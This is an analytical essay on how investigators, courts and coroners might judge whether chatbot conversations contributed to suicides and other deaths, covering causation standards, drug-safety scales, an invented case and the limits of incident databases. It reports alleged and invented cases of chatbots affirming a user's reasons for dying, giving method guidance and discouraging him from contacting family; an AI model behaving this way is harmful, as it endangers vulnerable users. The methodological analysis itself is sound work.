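In a 2026 social media trial in Los Angeles, jurors had to decide separately whether Meta and YouTube should have known of a danger to children, whether they had designed their products negligently, and whether the services were a "substantial factor" in the plaintiff's mental health problems (Fox Business, *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026). On 25 March, the jury found that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in the harm (Fortune, 2026). Ten jurors sided with the plaintiff on every question and two with the companies (Good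 Morning America, 2026). But the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, was alive to testify, and the jury did not have to decide who was responsible for a suicide.

Any finding on the outcome also has to separate the size of the chatbot's contribution from the investigator's confidence in it. An investigator might be 95 percent sure that a chatbot made a small difference, or think there is a 30 percent chance that it was decisive, and could describe either as a "possible" contribution.

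### Cause in American civil law

In an American civil case, the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not. Plaintiff Magazine, a trade publication for plaintiffs' lawyers, describes this as 51 percent confidence.

A *but-for cause* is a factor without which the death would not have happened when and as it did. To apply this test, an investigator has to decide what to remove. A public health researcher may want to know what would have happened if the person had never used a chatbot. In a negligence case, a court compares what happened with what would have happened if the same chatbot had replied as it should have. The two comparisons can give different answers because a chatbot that gave three terrible replies may also have given 50 helpful ones, and only the first comparison removes those too.

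California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in causing the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) traces this test to *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, a 1991 ruling by the state's highest court. The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would think had contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause.

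The substantial factor test is usually no easier to meet than the but-for test. The instruction includes an optional sentence saying that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, and according to the council's notes, the definition already includes the but-for test. Judges leave the sentence out when two causes were each enough to cause the harm alone. The textbook example is two fires that merge and burn down a house.

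A plaintiff does not have to rule out every other cause. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* covers negligence that combines with other causes, including ones that are nobody's fault. So even if a jury accepts OpenAI's point that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that doesn't by itself defeat his parents' claim, though it makes it harder for them to show that he would otherwise have lived.

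*Proximate cause* limits which causes carry legal responsibility. A landlord who evicts a tenant may be a but-for cause of the tenant's car crash on the way to the new flat, but nobody would make the landlord pay for the car. The law review article *Tortious Inducement to Suicide* calls proximate cause "only a synonym for public policy".

Legal policy on cause has mostly worked against bereaved families. In *The Suicide Rule*, Hemphill (2021) explains that courts traditionally treated the person's own decision to die as an *intervening act* that ended the defendant's liability for negligence. Courts in nearly every American jurisdiction still treat suicide as an unforeseeable result of negligence, with limited exceptions, according to a review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss new scholarship.

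California's version goes back to a 1960 appeal, *Tate v. Canonica*, which is reproduced on FindLaw. A widow and her children alleged that the defendants drove her husband to suicide by threatening him and humiliating him in front of friends, relatives and business associates. The judges said that someone who means to cause serious distress is liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the person who died knew what he was doing. Someone who was only negligent is liable only if the negligence led to a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, so the claim fails if the person could still have decided against it.

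The lawsuits against OpenAI mostly rely on negligence and product liability, so the harder branch of *Tate* matters most. Families have some ways around it. The judges noted that hospitals can be liable for failing to protect patients from themselves, and that under some state laws a saloonkeeper can be liable for a drinker's suicide even if the drink was only a contributing cause. A family could compare a chatbot that acted as a therapist to the hospital, and the company would reply that it never took on a patient. The judges also left open whether a voluntary suicide would still protect a defendant who could reasonably have foreseen it, which could be important when a user has mentioned suicide many times.

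Other states are less strict, and some scholars want the special rule abolished. In an airbag case discussed in HPY Law's *Can Text Messages Or An Airbag Cause A Suicide?*, South Carolina's highest court said the state has no general rule that suicide always breaks the chain of causation. Judges there first decide whether the suicide was unforeseeable as a matter of law, and if it wasn't, the question goes to the jury. *Abolishing the Suicide Rule* (Long, 2019) links the courts' reluctance to society's mixed feelings about suicide. According to the Jotwell review, Long's proposal would let families recover damages if the negligence was "especially likely to result in suicide".

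These rules are a poor basis for an investigator's finding. The same death, with the same log, could lead to liability in one state and not in another, although the chatbot made the same difference in both. A constitutional argument could also end a case before anyone weighs the evidence on cause. AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that if the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, most of these claims would probably fail. An investigator can report whether the person seemed able to resist the impulse and what the company knew, but should leave the term "proximate cause" to the court.

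### Psychological autopsy as evidence of cause

Jacobs and Klein-Benheim (1995), a psychiatrist and a research associate, make the main argument for using psychological autopsies to settle such cases. They found that courts used at least five tests of proximate cause in suicide cases: substantial factor, but-for cause, foreseeability, whether the person understood the act, and whether mental illness had made the act impossible to control. Using several cases as illustrations, they argue that an expert who reconstructs the person's life can help with all five.

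In one case, a healthy 39-year-old with no psychiatric history received a severe electric shock from a new drill. He became forgetful, tired and depressed, and about five weeks later he died by suicide. The psychological autopsy supported the conclusion that the shock led to depression and the depression to suicide. The evidence was about as strong as this method can provide, because he had been well before, many people saw him change, and doctors already knew that brain injury can lead to depression. Chatbot cases seldom have any of these advantages.

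In another case, the result depended on the legal test. The 55-year-old head of a Massachusetts bank killed himself as the bank's loans were failing, and left a note saying he feared his family would lose its wealth. To win compensation, his estate had to prove that an injury at work had left him of unsound mind. The judge dismissed the claim because the psychological autopsy found no depression or other disorder, even though the bank's troubles may well have been a but-for cause of his death.

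In a third case, a woman attempted suicide after a psychiatrist changed her medication, and later died. The jury found for the psychiatrist after an expert argued that the order of events didn't prove a connection. Likewise, the fact that a chatbot conversation ended an hour before a death doesn't prove that the two are connected.

The best-known case was the criminal trial of a Florida mother who had pushed her teenage daughter into nude dancing and taken much of her pay. The daughter killed herself in 1986. Prosecutors used a psychological autopsy to argue that the abuse was a significant contributory factor, without claiming it was the only cause. The jury convicted the mother of child abuse, among other charges, and an appeal court upheld the verdict in 1989. Jacobs and Klein-Benheim describe the psychological autopsy as their own, so they were defending a method that one or both had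 used in court.

The mother argued on appeal that psychiatrists did not generally accept the method. The judges saw no difference between testimony based on it and a psychiatrist's opinion on whether a defendant was sane at the time of a crime. That comparison is weak because a psychiatrist can usually examine a living defendant, and an opinion about sanity concerns the person's state of mind, not what caused it. Critics also object that experts prepare these reports for litigation and base them on hearsay.

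American judges use two main tests to decide whether a jury should hear an expert. Under *Frye*, a federal ruling from 1923, the method must have general acceptance in its field. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, the judge also considers whether the method is testable, whether researchers have published it, how often it is wrong and what standards govern its use. Jacobs and Klein-Benheim expected *Daubert* to make psychological autopsies easier to admit, because a method without general acceptance could still qualify.

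They were too optimistic about cases like these. Psychological autopsy has published procedures, but nobody knows how often experts are wrong about what contributed to a suicide, let alone what a chatbot contributed. Since December 2023, the federal rule on experts has also said explicitly that the party calling the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on reliable methods, reliably applied. This rule would apply to the federal suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate. The grouped cases are in California's state courts, where judges exclude speculative opinions and new scientific techniques need general acceptance.

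An expert can defend a description of how the person's sleep, mood and contacts changed, with a source for every date, much more easily than the claim that "ChatGPT caused this death". In Psychiatric Times, Hyler expects courts to ask experts whether chatbot exchanges were contributory. The expert should list the disputed facts on which the opinion depends. Jacobs and Klein-Benheim say it is not the expert's job to decide whether the underlying information is true, so a jury that rejects one of those facts needs to know whether the opinion still stands.

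### The English coroner and Molly Russell

English coroners use a test of cause that is easier to meet than the one used by courts that award damages. A coroner decides whether something probably made a more than minimal, negligible or trivial contribution to the death, where "probably" means more likely than not (the *balance of probabilities*). Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2020, this standard of proof has also applied to a conclusion of suicide, which previously required proof to the criminal standard.

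Andrew Walker, the coroner at Molly Russell's inquest, applied this test to online content in September 2022. In the six months before she died, Molly had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts, of which about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. A child psychiatrist who reviewed the material told the inquest that it would have made her feel more hopeless. Walker found that what she had seen online probably harmed her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". He did not think it safe to record a suicide, and instead recorded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content.

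Walker based his finding on the quantity and content of the material Molly saw, her age and illness, and a psychiatrist's judgement. He did not have to find that she would have lived without Instagram, and he didn't try to divide responsibility between her depression and the posts. He also had no comparison group to show how other depressed 14-year-olds fared after seeing similar material. This standard is reasonable for an inquest, whose purpose is to explain one death and perhaps prevent others. By law, a coroner may not word a conclusion so that it appears to decide civil liability.

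A coroner could apply the same test to a chatbot, and might have better evidence. A chatbot user answers each message, so the log may show how the person reacted to it, whereas a post that Molly scrolled past may have meant nothing to her.

### Scales from drug safety

Doctors who suspect that a medicine has harmed a patient face a similar problem, since the patient was usually ill already. They have developed scales to rate how likely the connection is. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which works with the World Health Organization, uses the categories "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", plus two for reports that need more data or can't be assessed. For a "probable" connection, the timing must be reasonable, the patient's illness or other drugs must be unlikely explanations, and the patient must have improved after stopping the drug. If the illness could also explain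 what happened, the connection is only "possible".

The *Naranjo score*, from 1981, turns the judgement into ten questions with points for each answer. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

| Evidence | Use with a conversation | Problem after a death |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Works well, because the log dates every message | The log may not show when the distress began |
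| Dose | Hours and messages are easy to count | Distress may be driving the use, and a death has no degrees of severity |
| Known mechanism | Lost sleep is a known risk, but the effect of flattering replies is unproven | Nobody can test the mechanism in this person |
| Alternative explanations | Interviews and medical records can reveal illness, debt or a break-up | There is almost always at least one |
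| Effect of stopping | A week without the chatbot may be informative | Nobody can see whether the death "improves" |
| Effect of restarting | A return to the chatbot may be informative | Impossible for the death itself |

The Naranjo score does not work for suicides. If someone with a history of depression used a chatbot and then died by suicide, the case would get 2 points because the death followed the chatbot use and 1 because an official confirmed it, and lose 1 because the depression could explain it. The questions about stopping, restarting and a placebo cannot be answered, so they score 0. Almost every such case would therefore score 2, or "possible", whether the chatbot had encouraged the suicide or only helped with an unrelated task.

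The drug scale has no item for content because every tablet in a packet contains the same drug. A scale for chatbots would need one, covering what the replies approved of, what they discouraged and how the person responded.

Drug scales fit part of Bowen Wan's case much better. If she followed the schedule that her parents say ChatGPT wrote for stopping her epilepsy drug, and described her symptoms as she went, her messages might show whether she got worse after each reduction. A doctor could then grade how likely it is that the withdrawal caused her seizures. Showing that ChatGPT's advice led her to stop the drug would still require a different kind of evidence.

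### When a doubled risk counts as proof

If researchers knew how much chatbot use raised the risk of suicide, they could estimate the chance that it was responsible for a particular death. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people who don't use chatbots heavily die by suicide in a year, compared with 25 in every 100,000 heavy users, and that the groups are otherwise alike. The relative risk, or RR, is 2.5. Of the 25 deaths among heavy users, 10 would have been expected anyway, so the chance that a given death is one of the 15 extra ones is 15 ÷ 25, or 60 percent.

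The general formula follows in the same way. If the ordinary rate is R, the rate among heavy users is RR × R and the extra part is (RR − 1) × R. Dividing the extra part by the whole gives:

Probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

The estimated probability that an exposure caused a given case is 33 percent at a relative risk of 1.5, exactly 50 percent at 2 and 67 percent at 3. Some American courts have therefore read a relative risk above 2 as "more likely than not". When *Daubert* returned to a federal appeal court in 1995, the judges wanted evidence that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

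The formula gives a reliable result only if the study behind it is sound. In the invented case-control study of 100 suicides, the crude odds ratio of 2.04 would give a 51 percent probability of causation, just over the 50 percent threshold for winning a case. After the researchers separated people by earlier depression, the odds ratio was 1 and the probability fell to zero.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object that the formula can be wrong even if the study is perfect. It counts only extra deaths, but an exposure can also bring forward a death that would have happened anyway. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 heavy users would have died in a given year without chatbots, and that 15 die with them. The formula gives 33 percent, because 5 of the 15 deaths are extra. But if chatbots also made the other ten users die a few months earlier within the same year, chatbots contributed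 to all 15 deaths. The study could not reveal this, because the yearly count would be the same. Each of those ten deaths would still meet the but-for test, because without chatbots it would not have happened when it did.

Benefits can also hide causation. If chatbots prevented as many deaths as they caused, the relative risk would be 1 and the formula would give zero.

The probability of causation that the formula gives is best read as a minimum. A sound relative risk above 2 is good evidence that most deaths in the exposed group would not have happened as they did without the exposure. A figure below 2 does not show the opposite, so a court that dismisses every claim below 2 is making a mistake. The result is also an average over the whole group. If a study found that the risk was highest among people who had received chatbot replies approving of suicide, the figure for that group should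 be used for someone who had received such replies. No published study has yet compared chatbot use between people who died by suicide and controls, so any expert who offers a probability of causation today has made up the relative risk it depends on.

### One invented case

The effect of the different standards is easiest to see if the facts stay the same. Every detail here is invented.

Mark was 34 and had received treatment for depression at 26. He lost his job on 3 March, and his sister says he stopped returning her calls that week. On 10 March he began talking to a chatbot, and over the next six weeks he used it almost every night, for one hour at first and later for three. He first mentioned suicide on 20 March. From 1 to 5 April he stayed with his brother and didn't open the app, and his brother says he slept and ate better. Two nights after he got home, he was writing about suicide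 again. He died by suicide on 21 April, after putting his accounts in order and writing to both siblings.

The log contains 40 messages about suicide. In 31 cases the chatbot urged him to call a crisis line or someone he trusted, and in five it carried on without comment. The other four replies broke the company's written policy. In three of them, the chatbot told him that his reasons for dying made sense. The fourth came on 19 April, after he wrote that he might ring his sister. The chatbot suggested he stay and keep talking instead, and he did not ring her.

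After reading everything, the investigator thinks it 70 percent likely that the four replies added materially to his hopelessness or isolation, and 40 percent likely that he would have survived 21 April if those replies had followed the policy. These are judgements, and another investigator might choose different numbers. Suppose also that a good study has found a relative risk of 1.6 for people who use a chatbot as heavily as he did.

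| Standard | Question on these facts | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Would he probably have survived that day if the four replies had followed the policy? | No, at 40 percent |
| California's substantial factor | Did the replies contribute, and would he probably have lived without them? | Not met, although jurors might put the chance above half |
| *Tate*, for negligence | Did the replies produce an impulse he could not control? | Probably not, given his preparations |
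| South Carolina's foreseeability | Was his suicide foreseeable after 40 messages about it? | Probably a matter for the jury, but the family must also prove cause |
| English coroner | Did the replies probably make a more than minimal contribution? | Yes, at 70 percent |
| Uppsala categories | Could illness also explain the death? | Possible |
| Naranjo score | How many points does the death score? | 2, possible |
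| Probability of causation | What is 0.6 ÷ 1.6? | 37.5 percent, so not shown |

The coroner's finding is consistent with the one on but-for cause. Something can add to a person's despair even if the person would have died without it, and the investigator's two percentages reflect this.

The investigator should also consider what might have happened without any chatbot. Mark might have slept more and rung his sister in March, but he would also have missed 31 suggestions to get help and might have had nobody to talk to at two in the morning. The investigator could easily reach a different figure for this comparison than for the four bad replies, and should report both.

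The Naranjo score changes if the outcome is his suicidal thoughts instead of his death. The thoughts appeared after he began using the chatbot (2 points), faded while he was away from it (1), returned when he went back (2) and grew more frequent as his hours rose (1). Subtracting 1 for the earlier depression leaves 5, which is "probable". But he spent those five days away from the chatbot with his brother, which may be why he felt better. The log is also poor evidence of his thoughts that week, since he wasn't typing anything.

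One more message could change the finding more than any of these formulas. If Mark had answered the reply of 19 April with "OK, I won't bother her", the investigator would have direct evidence that the reply had affected what he did, and might raise the estimate from 40 percent to more than half. If he had told a friend on 8 March that he meant to die in April, the estimate would fall sharply. An investigator should therefore look most closely at what the person wrote and did right after the disputed replies.

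### Wording the finding

Readers will interpret "linked to", "contributed to" and "caused" according to what they already believe unless an investigator defines each phrase by a fixed level of evidence. Investigators shouldn't use "linked" as a finding, because it means only that somebody has mentioned a chatbot. The following grades combine the coroner's test with the but-for test.

| Grade | When to use it | Suggested wording |
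|---|---|---|
| Cannot assess | Records that could change the answer are missing | "The surviving records do not allow a finding on whether the exchanges affected this death." |
| Unlikely | The plan clearly came before the exchanges, or they had little to do with it | "The exchanges probably made no material difference to this death." |
| Possible contribution | The content and timing fit, but other explanations are at least as good | "The exchanges may have contributed to this death, but the evidence does not show that they probably did." |
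| Probable contribution | The person's own words or actions suggest a material effect | "The exchanges probably contributed to this death, together with the other factors named here." |
| Probable but-for cause | The person would probably have survived that day without the exchanges | "Without these exchanges, this person would probably not have died when they did." |

The scale has no grade for certainty, because nobody can know how the person's last weeks would have gone without the chatbot. Only the highest grade supports the word "caused", and even then only a court or coroner should use it. Where the evidence concerns particular replies, the investigator should identify them by date instead of writing "the exchanges".

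The finding in Mark's case could read: "Four of the chatbot's replies broke the company's policy. They probably contributed to his death, together with his depression and the loss of his job. The evidence does not show that he would probably have survived if those replies had followed the policy."

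## What incident databases and death registers can support

Few chatbot-linked deaths have had a finding on cause. Researchers who want to count these deaths or find out what they have in common have to use collections compiled for other purposes. Some are built from news reports, which favour dramatic cases. Others record deaths directly but rarely have a field for chatbot use.

### The Montreal review

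*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon and colleagues, 2026), by a research team in Montreal, is the most systematic collection of news reports. The team searched Google News for terms such as "ChatGPT" combined with terms such as "suicide", "psychosis" or "hospitalization". They used a private browser window so that earlier searches would not affect the results, and screened the first 100 results for each query. Of 214 articles, 71 met the criteria, which included being in English or French and describing a specific case. Two coders filled in a form for each article, and grouping articles about the same event gave 36 cases.

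Many of the results cover only the 61 articles with complete coding. Of these, 35 reported a death by suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalisation. The evidence was mainly chat logs or screenshots in 34 articles, family testimony in eight, a lawsuit in seven and police or medical documents in one. Only four of the 71 articles mentioned an alternative explanation for what happened, and 38 gave no clear information about the person's psychiatric history.

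Of the articles Hudon and colleagues studied, 33 used "alleged", 14 used "contributed to" and five used "caused". These verbs were more cautious than the researchers had predicted, as they expected many articles to use causal language that went beyond their evidence. Of the five articles that used "caused", only one relied on chat logs, while two relied on family testimony and two on other or unidentified evidence.

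These are all percentages of articles, although the review's abstract calls the 61 articles "cases". If ten newspapers cover one boy's suicide and one covers a woman's hospital stay, suicides make up 91 percent of the articles but half the cases. The 35 articles about suicide could describe a handful of people or as many as 30. All ten articles about Character.AI concerned minors, but they could all be about one or two children. The researchers have published the dataset, so a reader could recount the results by case.

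The review also covers a much shorter period than the team searched. They looked for articles from November 2022 onwards, but the ones they included date from 16 September 2025 to 19 January 2026, probably because Google News ranked recent articles highest. The death of a Belgian man after weeks of talking to a chatbot made international news in 2023, but the review doesn't include the original coverage.

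Lawsuits strongly influenced what journalists covered, and at least 42 of the 71 articles mentioned one. Hudon and colleagues point out that a lawsuit gives a reporter a ready-made story, identifiable people and documents to quote. A death is therefore more likely to appear in the review if the family found the chat log, hired a lawyer and had a case worth suing over.

### One death in two databases

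The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms. Anyone can submit a report, and one incident can have many reports. The database's rule is to group a new case under a known incident, as a "variant", if both have the same causes, harms and AI system. This works well for repeated errors by the same camera, but applied strictly to ChatGPT, it could combine several people's deaths into one entry. However, the editors have given at least one other ChatGPT user's suicide its own entry.

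The AI Incident Database lists Adam Raine's death as incident 1192, under the title *16-Year-Old Allegedly Received Suicide Method Guidance from ChatGPT Before Death* (2025). The entry has a named editor, Daniel Atherton, and almost every claim in it is qualified with "allegedly" or "reportedly". It dates from 26 August 2025, the day Raine's parents sued and more than four months after he died.

The entry has eight reports attached, but fewer than eight independent sources. Two are the same BBC article at different web addresses. Another is OpenAI's statement defending itself in the litigation, which is counted as a report of the incident. A fourth is a Washington Post feature about a girl whose troubles began after fifth grade. Software chose the risk category, "overreliance and unsafe use", and suggested similar incidents based on wording, including one in which a security robot ran over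 a child in a shopping centre.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also runs a monitor of AI incidents, but it relies much more on software. An AI system summarises articles and labels an article an "AI incident" if the use of AI directly or indirectly led to harm. The OECD warns readers in a disclaimer not to report the contents as its official view.

The OECD's first entry on Raine, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), lists more than 30 articles, mostly in Spanish. Four have almost the same headline, which suggests that four outlets ran one agency story. The software gives a separate reason for labelling each article. In some of these reasons ChatGPT's part in the death is "alleged", and in another its use "directly led to harm to a person".

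The Raine case appears to have at least two more entries. OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) dates from November, describes a 16-year-old whose parents were suing, and includes OpenAI's denial. OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) dates from April, when his mother was campaigning for new legislation. The first two of the three summaries present the family's claims as allegations, but the third states as fact that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm, although no court had ruled on cause in the meantime.

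A fourth entry, OECD's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths Through Harmful Reinforcement*, combines the Soelberg case with the suicide of a teenager who may also be Raine. The title mentions two deaths, but the two cases involved three, those of the teenager, Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams. Someone who counted each OECD entry as one death could therefore count Raine four times and miss Adams.

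The software's summaries can also state a cause that an inquest has not established. The OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026) concerns Luca Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire in England, and states that ChatGPT's failure to withhold harmful information "directly contributed to his death". A police officer told the inquest that Walker had asked ChatGPT about suicide the night before his death and had bypassed its suggestion to contact a helpline. This testimony is good evidence that the exchange took place, but not of what he would have done without it. The summary cites no finding by the coroner that the exchange contributed to his death.

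A database entry is a convenient index to the press coverage and court documents. But entries and reports can't be added up to count deaths. A correct count would still have no denominator, and at current levels of use, thousands of users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots played no part.

### Violent deaths in the United States

Official registers avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on a journalist or lawyer taking an interest. The largest American one for these purposes is the National Violent Death Reporting System, which covers suicides, homicides, deaths of undetermined intent, killings by police and accidental shootings. *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025) describes its records as containing more than 600 variables plus narratives. State staff write the narratives, usually 150 to 300 words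 each, from police and coroners' reports, suicide notes and interviews with relatives.

Montana DPHHS's *Variables Collected in NVDRS Web System* (2022) lists the variables in the National Violent Death Reporting System as of July 2022, four months before ChatGPT was released. They include current depressed mood and diagnosed mental health problems. Unless the system has since added a variable for chatbots, the record of a death like Sophie Rottenberg's would show the connection to a chatbot only if someone mentioned it in the narrative. Her family found the chat log five months after she died, and the local investigation may well have been over by then.

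Researchers can search the narratives for information the variables omit. *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities* used a language model to look for a new variable, the dead person's contact with legal professionals, and got annotations about as good as fully manual ones. Developing the coding instructions took hours instead of weeks. Researchers could search for chatbot use in the same way with fairly little work. But if the police never opened the person's phone, the narrative won't mention a chatbot, and software can't distinguish that case from one in which the person never used a chatbot.

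Staff in different states also seem to apply the same labels in different ways when they record suicides. *A natural language processing approach to detect inconsistencies in death investigation notes* (2024) analysed 267,804 suicides from 2003 to 2020 by training software to recognise the recorded circumstances. Adding one state's own records to the training data improved the software's score by 5.4 percent on that state and lowered it by 1.1 percent on the others. If one state began to report many more suicides involving chatbots, its staff might simply have started looking for them.

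Researchers also have to wait for the data. *Research Domain Criteria and Deaths by Suicide*, published in March 2026, examined deaths from 2020 and 2021. At that pace, a study of deaths in 2025 would come out in about 2030, when most of the models involved will probably have been out of use for a long time.

### Child death reviews

In England, local panels review every child's death, whatever the cause. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Child death reviews*, the panel's office must notify the National Child Mortality Database within 24 hours of hearing of a death. The agencies that knew the child then fill in more detailed forms, which the department recommends but does not appear to require.

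The Department of Health and Social Care's *Supplementary reporting form* (2026) for suicides and self-harm has tick boxes for six social media platforms, three mental health apps, and upsetting films and programmes, but none for chatbots. A professional who knew that a child had confided in ChatGPT could record this under internet use, other apps, other factors, or the question about whom the child had told of suicidal thoughts.

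The team that runs the child mortality database warns that its free-text searches find only exact matches to the chosen terms (NCMD, 2026). A search for "chatbot" would miss a child whose form mentions only "Character.AI" or "talking to an AI", so anyone requesting a search should supply a long list of product names and common phrases.

American review teams also have a shared form, the National Center for Fatality Review & Prevention's *CDR Report Form*, which combines information from several agencies about the circumstances of a death and the main risk factors. Adding one question about chatbot use to each country's form would cover many deaths that never reach the news.

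The form should ask whether the child had discussed suicide with a chatbot, and whether the person filling it in had seen the messages or only heard about them. Asking only whether the child used a chatbot would be less useful. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 64 percent of American teenagers used chatbots, so professionals would answer yes for most teenagers who died, even if chatbots made no difference.

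### Coroners' prevention reports

Coroners in England and Wales must write a *prevention of future deaths report* when an investigation reveals a continuing risk to other people. They send it to whoever could reduce the risk, and the recipient has 56 days to respond. Under the official guidance, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Chapter 16*, the matter reported doesn't have to have caused the death. A coroner could therefore report a dangerous reply in a chat log even without finding that it contributed to the death.

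These reports already reach technology companies. In October 2022 the coroner in Molly Russell's case sent one to Meta, Pinterest, Twitter, Snapchat and the government, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022). Gritt (2025), in *Leo Barber*, addressed one to Google after a child's suicide. InquestIQ (2025) reproduces his concern about harmful online material from providers outside England and Wales, which coroners' new powers to obtain information may not reach.

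No published prevention report appears to name a chatbot. One could be easy to overlook, because the Barber report was sent to Google and yet none of its three categories refers to the internet. The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine says coroners send around 450 such reports a year, and it describes an online tracker for searching them. Language models have also reproduced manual reviews of the reports, so a regular search for any that mention chatbots would be quite feasible.

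Even so, researchers can infer very little from the absence of a report. Under guidance issued in May 2026, coroners have no duty to look for evidence on wider matters that might lead to one (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). If nobody shows the coroner a chat log, the investigation uncovers nothing about the chatbot that the coroner could report.

A chatbot can also feature in an inquest without being a suspected cause. Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death*, an automated summary and so a weak source, describes a 23-year-old woman who had been dead for about a year when she was found. The last activity on her phone was messages to ChatGPT asking for help. Police found no clear sign of suicidal intent, and the coroner recorded an open conclusion. The messages help to date her death, but they don't show that ChatGPT contributed to it. A database that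 collected every inquest mentioning ChatGPT would still include her case.

### What companies have to report

Companies could in principle report deaths themselves, since they hold the logs. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to tell national authorities about serious incidents, including ones that lead to a death only indirectly. However, the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary chatbots or companion apps. Providers that are covered must report a death within ten days of becoming aware of it. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest.

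Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind that run ChatGPT, have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A companion app that runs on a smaller model could fall outside both duties, and providers can't report deaths they don't know about.

As signed in October 2025, California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but they don't have to report deaths. If the law's reporting rule had applied to ChatGPT in 2025, OpenAI would have had to include the more than 100 referrals it counts in Raine's chats in its annual total, but it would not have had to report his death.

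American states may yet fill this gap in different ways. Legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors signed 16, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services. But if each state uses its own definition of a reportable incident, the totals will be no easier to compare than the states' suicide records.

| System | What starts a record | Deaths it would miss |
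|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database and OECD monitor | Press coverage or, for the database, a submission | Any that nobody made public |
| US violent death system | A violent death or one of undetermined intent | Natural deaths like Bowen Wan's, and accidents like Thongbue Wongbandue's fall |
| English child death reviews | The death of any child | Those of all adults |
| Coroners' prevention reports | An investigation that reveals a risk to others | Those where nobody looked at the chats |
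| EU reporting duties | A provider that learns of a serious incident | Those the company never hears about, and many on smaller apps |
| California's SB 243 | A yearly count of crisis referrals | All of them |

Wan's death would be the hardest to find. Even the Montreal review would have left it out, because the researchers excluded articles about non-psychiatric harm. Without her parents' lawsuit, researchers probably couldn't know that a chatbot was involved.

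### Signals and the drug-safety comparison

Defenders of incident databases reply that the databases are meant to identify signals, or patterns that deserve investigation, not to prove cause. Drug regulators work this way. A valid report of a side effect needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. The reporter doesn't have to show that the drug was responsible. Hudon and colleagues likewise describe their findings as a source of hypotheses.

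This is a good defence, because many more people might be harmed if regulators had to wait for a case-control study before noticing a problem. Coroners' reports have already served as a signal for another online danger. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Missed chances, lost lives* (2025) draws on 40 of them to argue for action on suicide forums and related risks. Because these reports are separate, they are a much stronger signal than the same number of articles about one lawsuit would be.

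Drug regulators can also work without a denominator, meaning they don't need to know how many people took each drug. They compare the share of one drug's reports that concern a particular harm with the share for other drugs. If 20 percent of the reports on a drug concern liver damage, compared with 5 percent for other drugs, the *proportional reporting ratio* is 20 ÷ 5, or 4. A common threshold for looking further is a ratio of at least 2, with three or more cases.

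This method can mislead when applied to news articles, as figures from the Montreal review show. The outcome was fatal in eight of the ten articles about Character.AI (80%) and in 31 of the 49 coded articles about ChatGPT (63%). The ratio is about 1.3, which makes Character.AI look slightly worse. But all the Character.AI articles concerned minors, and articles about minors nearly always reported a death. The review's tables imply that all 11 articles about minors who used ChatGPT did so. Among minors, the ratio is therefore 80% ÷ 100%, or 0.8, which makes ChatGPT look slightly worse. Little can be concluded from either ratio, because the articles may describe only a few children.

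Drug-safety staff try to merge duplicate reports before calculating anything, and they can ask the reporting doctor for more information. The AI databases have some merging of duplicates but almost no follow-up. Drug regulators can also usually estimate how many people take a drug, and they know exactly what is in it.

Even with these advantages, a signal may change little. The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine discusses clozapine, a schizophrenia drug linked to more than 7,000 deaths since 1990. Coroners have written prevention reports in 17 cases since 2013, and the British medicines regulator has issued several warnings. The number of deaths has kept rising, so the centre questions how well coroners' findings reach doctors. Because these deaths are only linked to clozapine, the total doesn't show how many deaths the drug caused or prevented.

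### A minimum record

The databases would produce better signals if they kept one record per death, with a stable number for the person who died, and added every article or lawsuit about the death to that record. Six further fields would help readers judge how strong a conclusion each record can support. The last column applies these fields to the Raine case.

| Field | What to enter | Adam Raine |
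|---|---|---|
| Evidence tier | 1: official finding. 2: full log and other records, checked by a neutral reader. 3: court filings or extracts that one side chose. 4: press or family account only | 3 |
| Source independence | How many separate origins the information has, however many articles repeat it | Mainly the chat log, plus people who knew him |
| Log status | Complete, partial, sealed, refused, lost or never requested | With the court, partly sealed |
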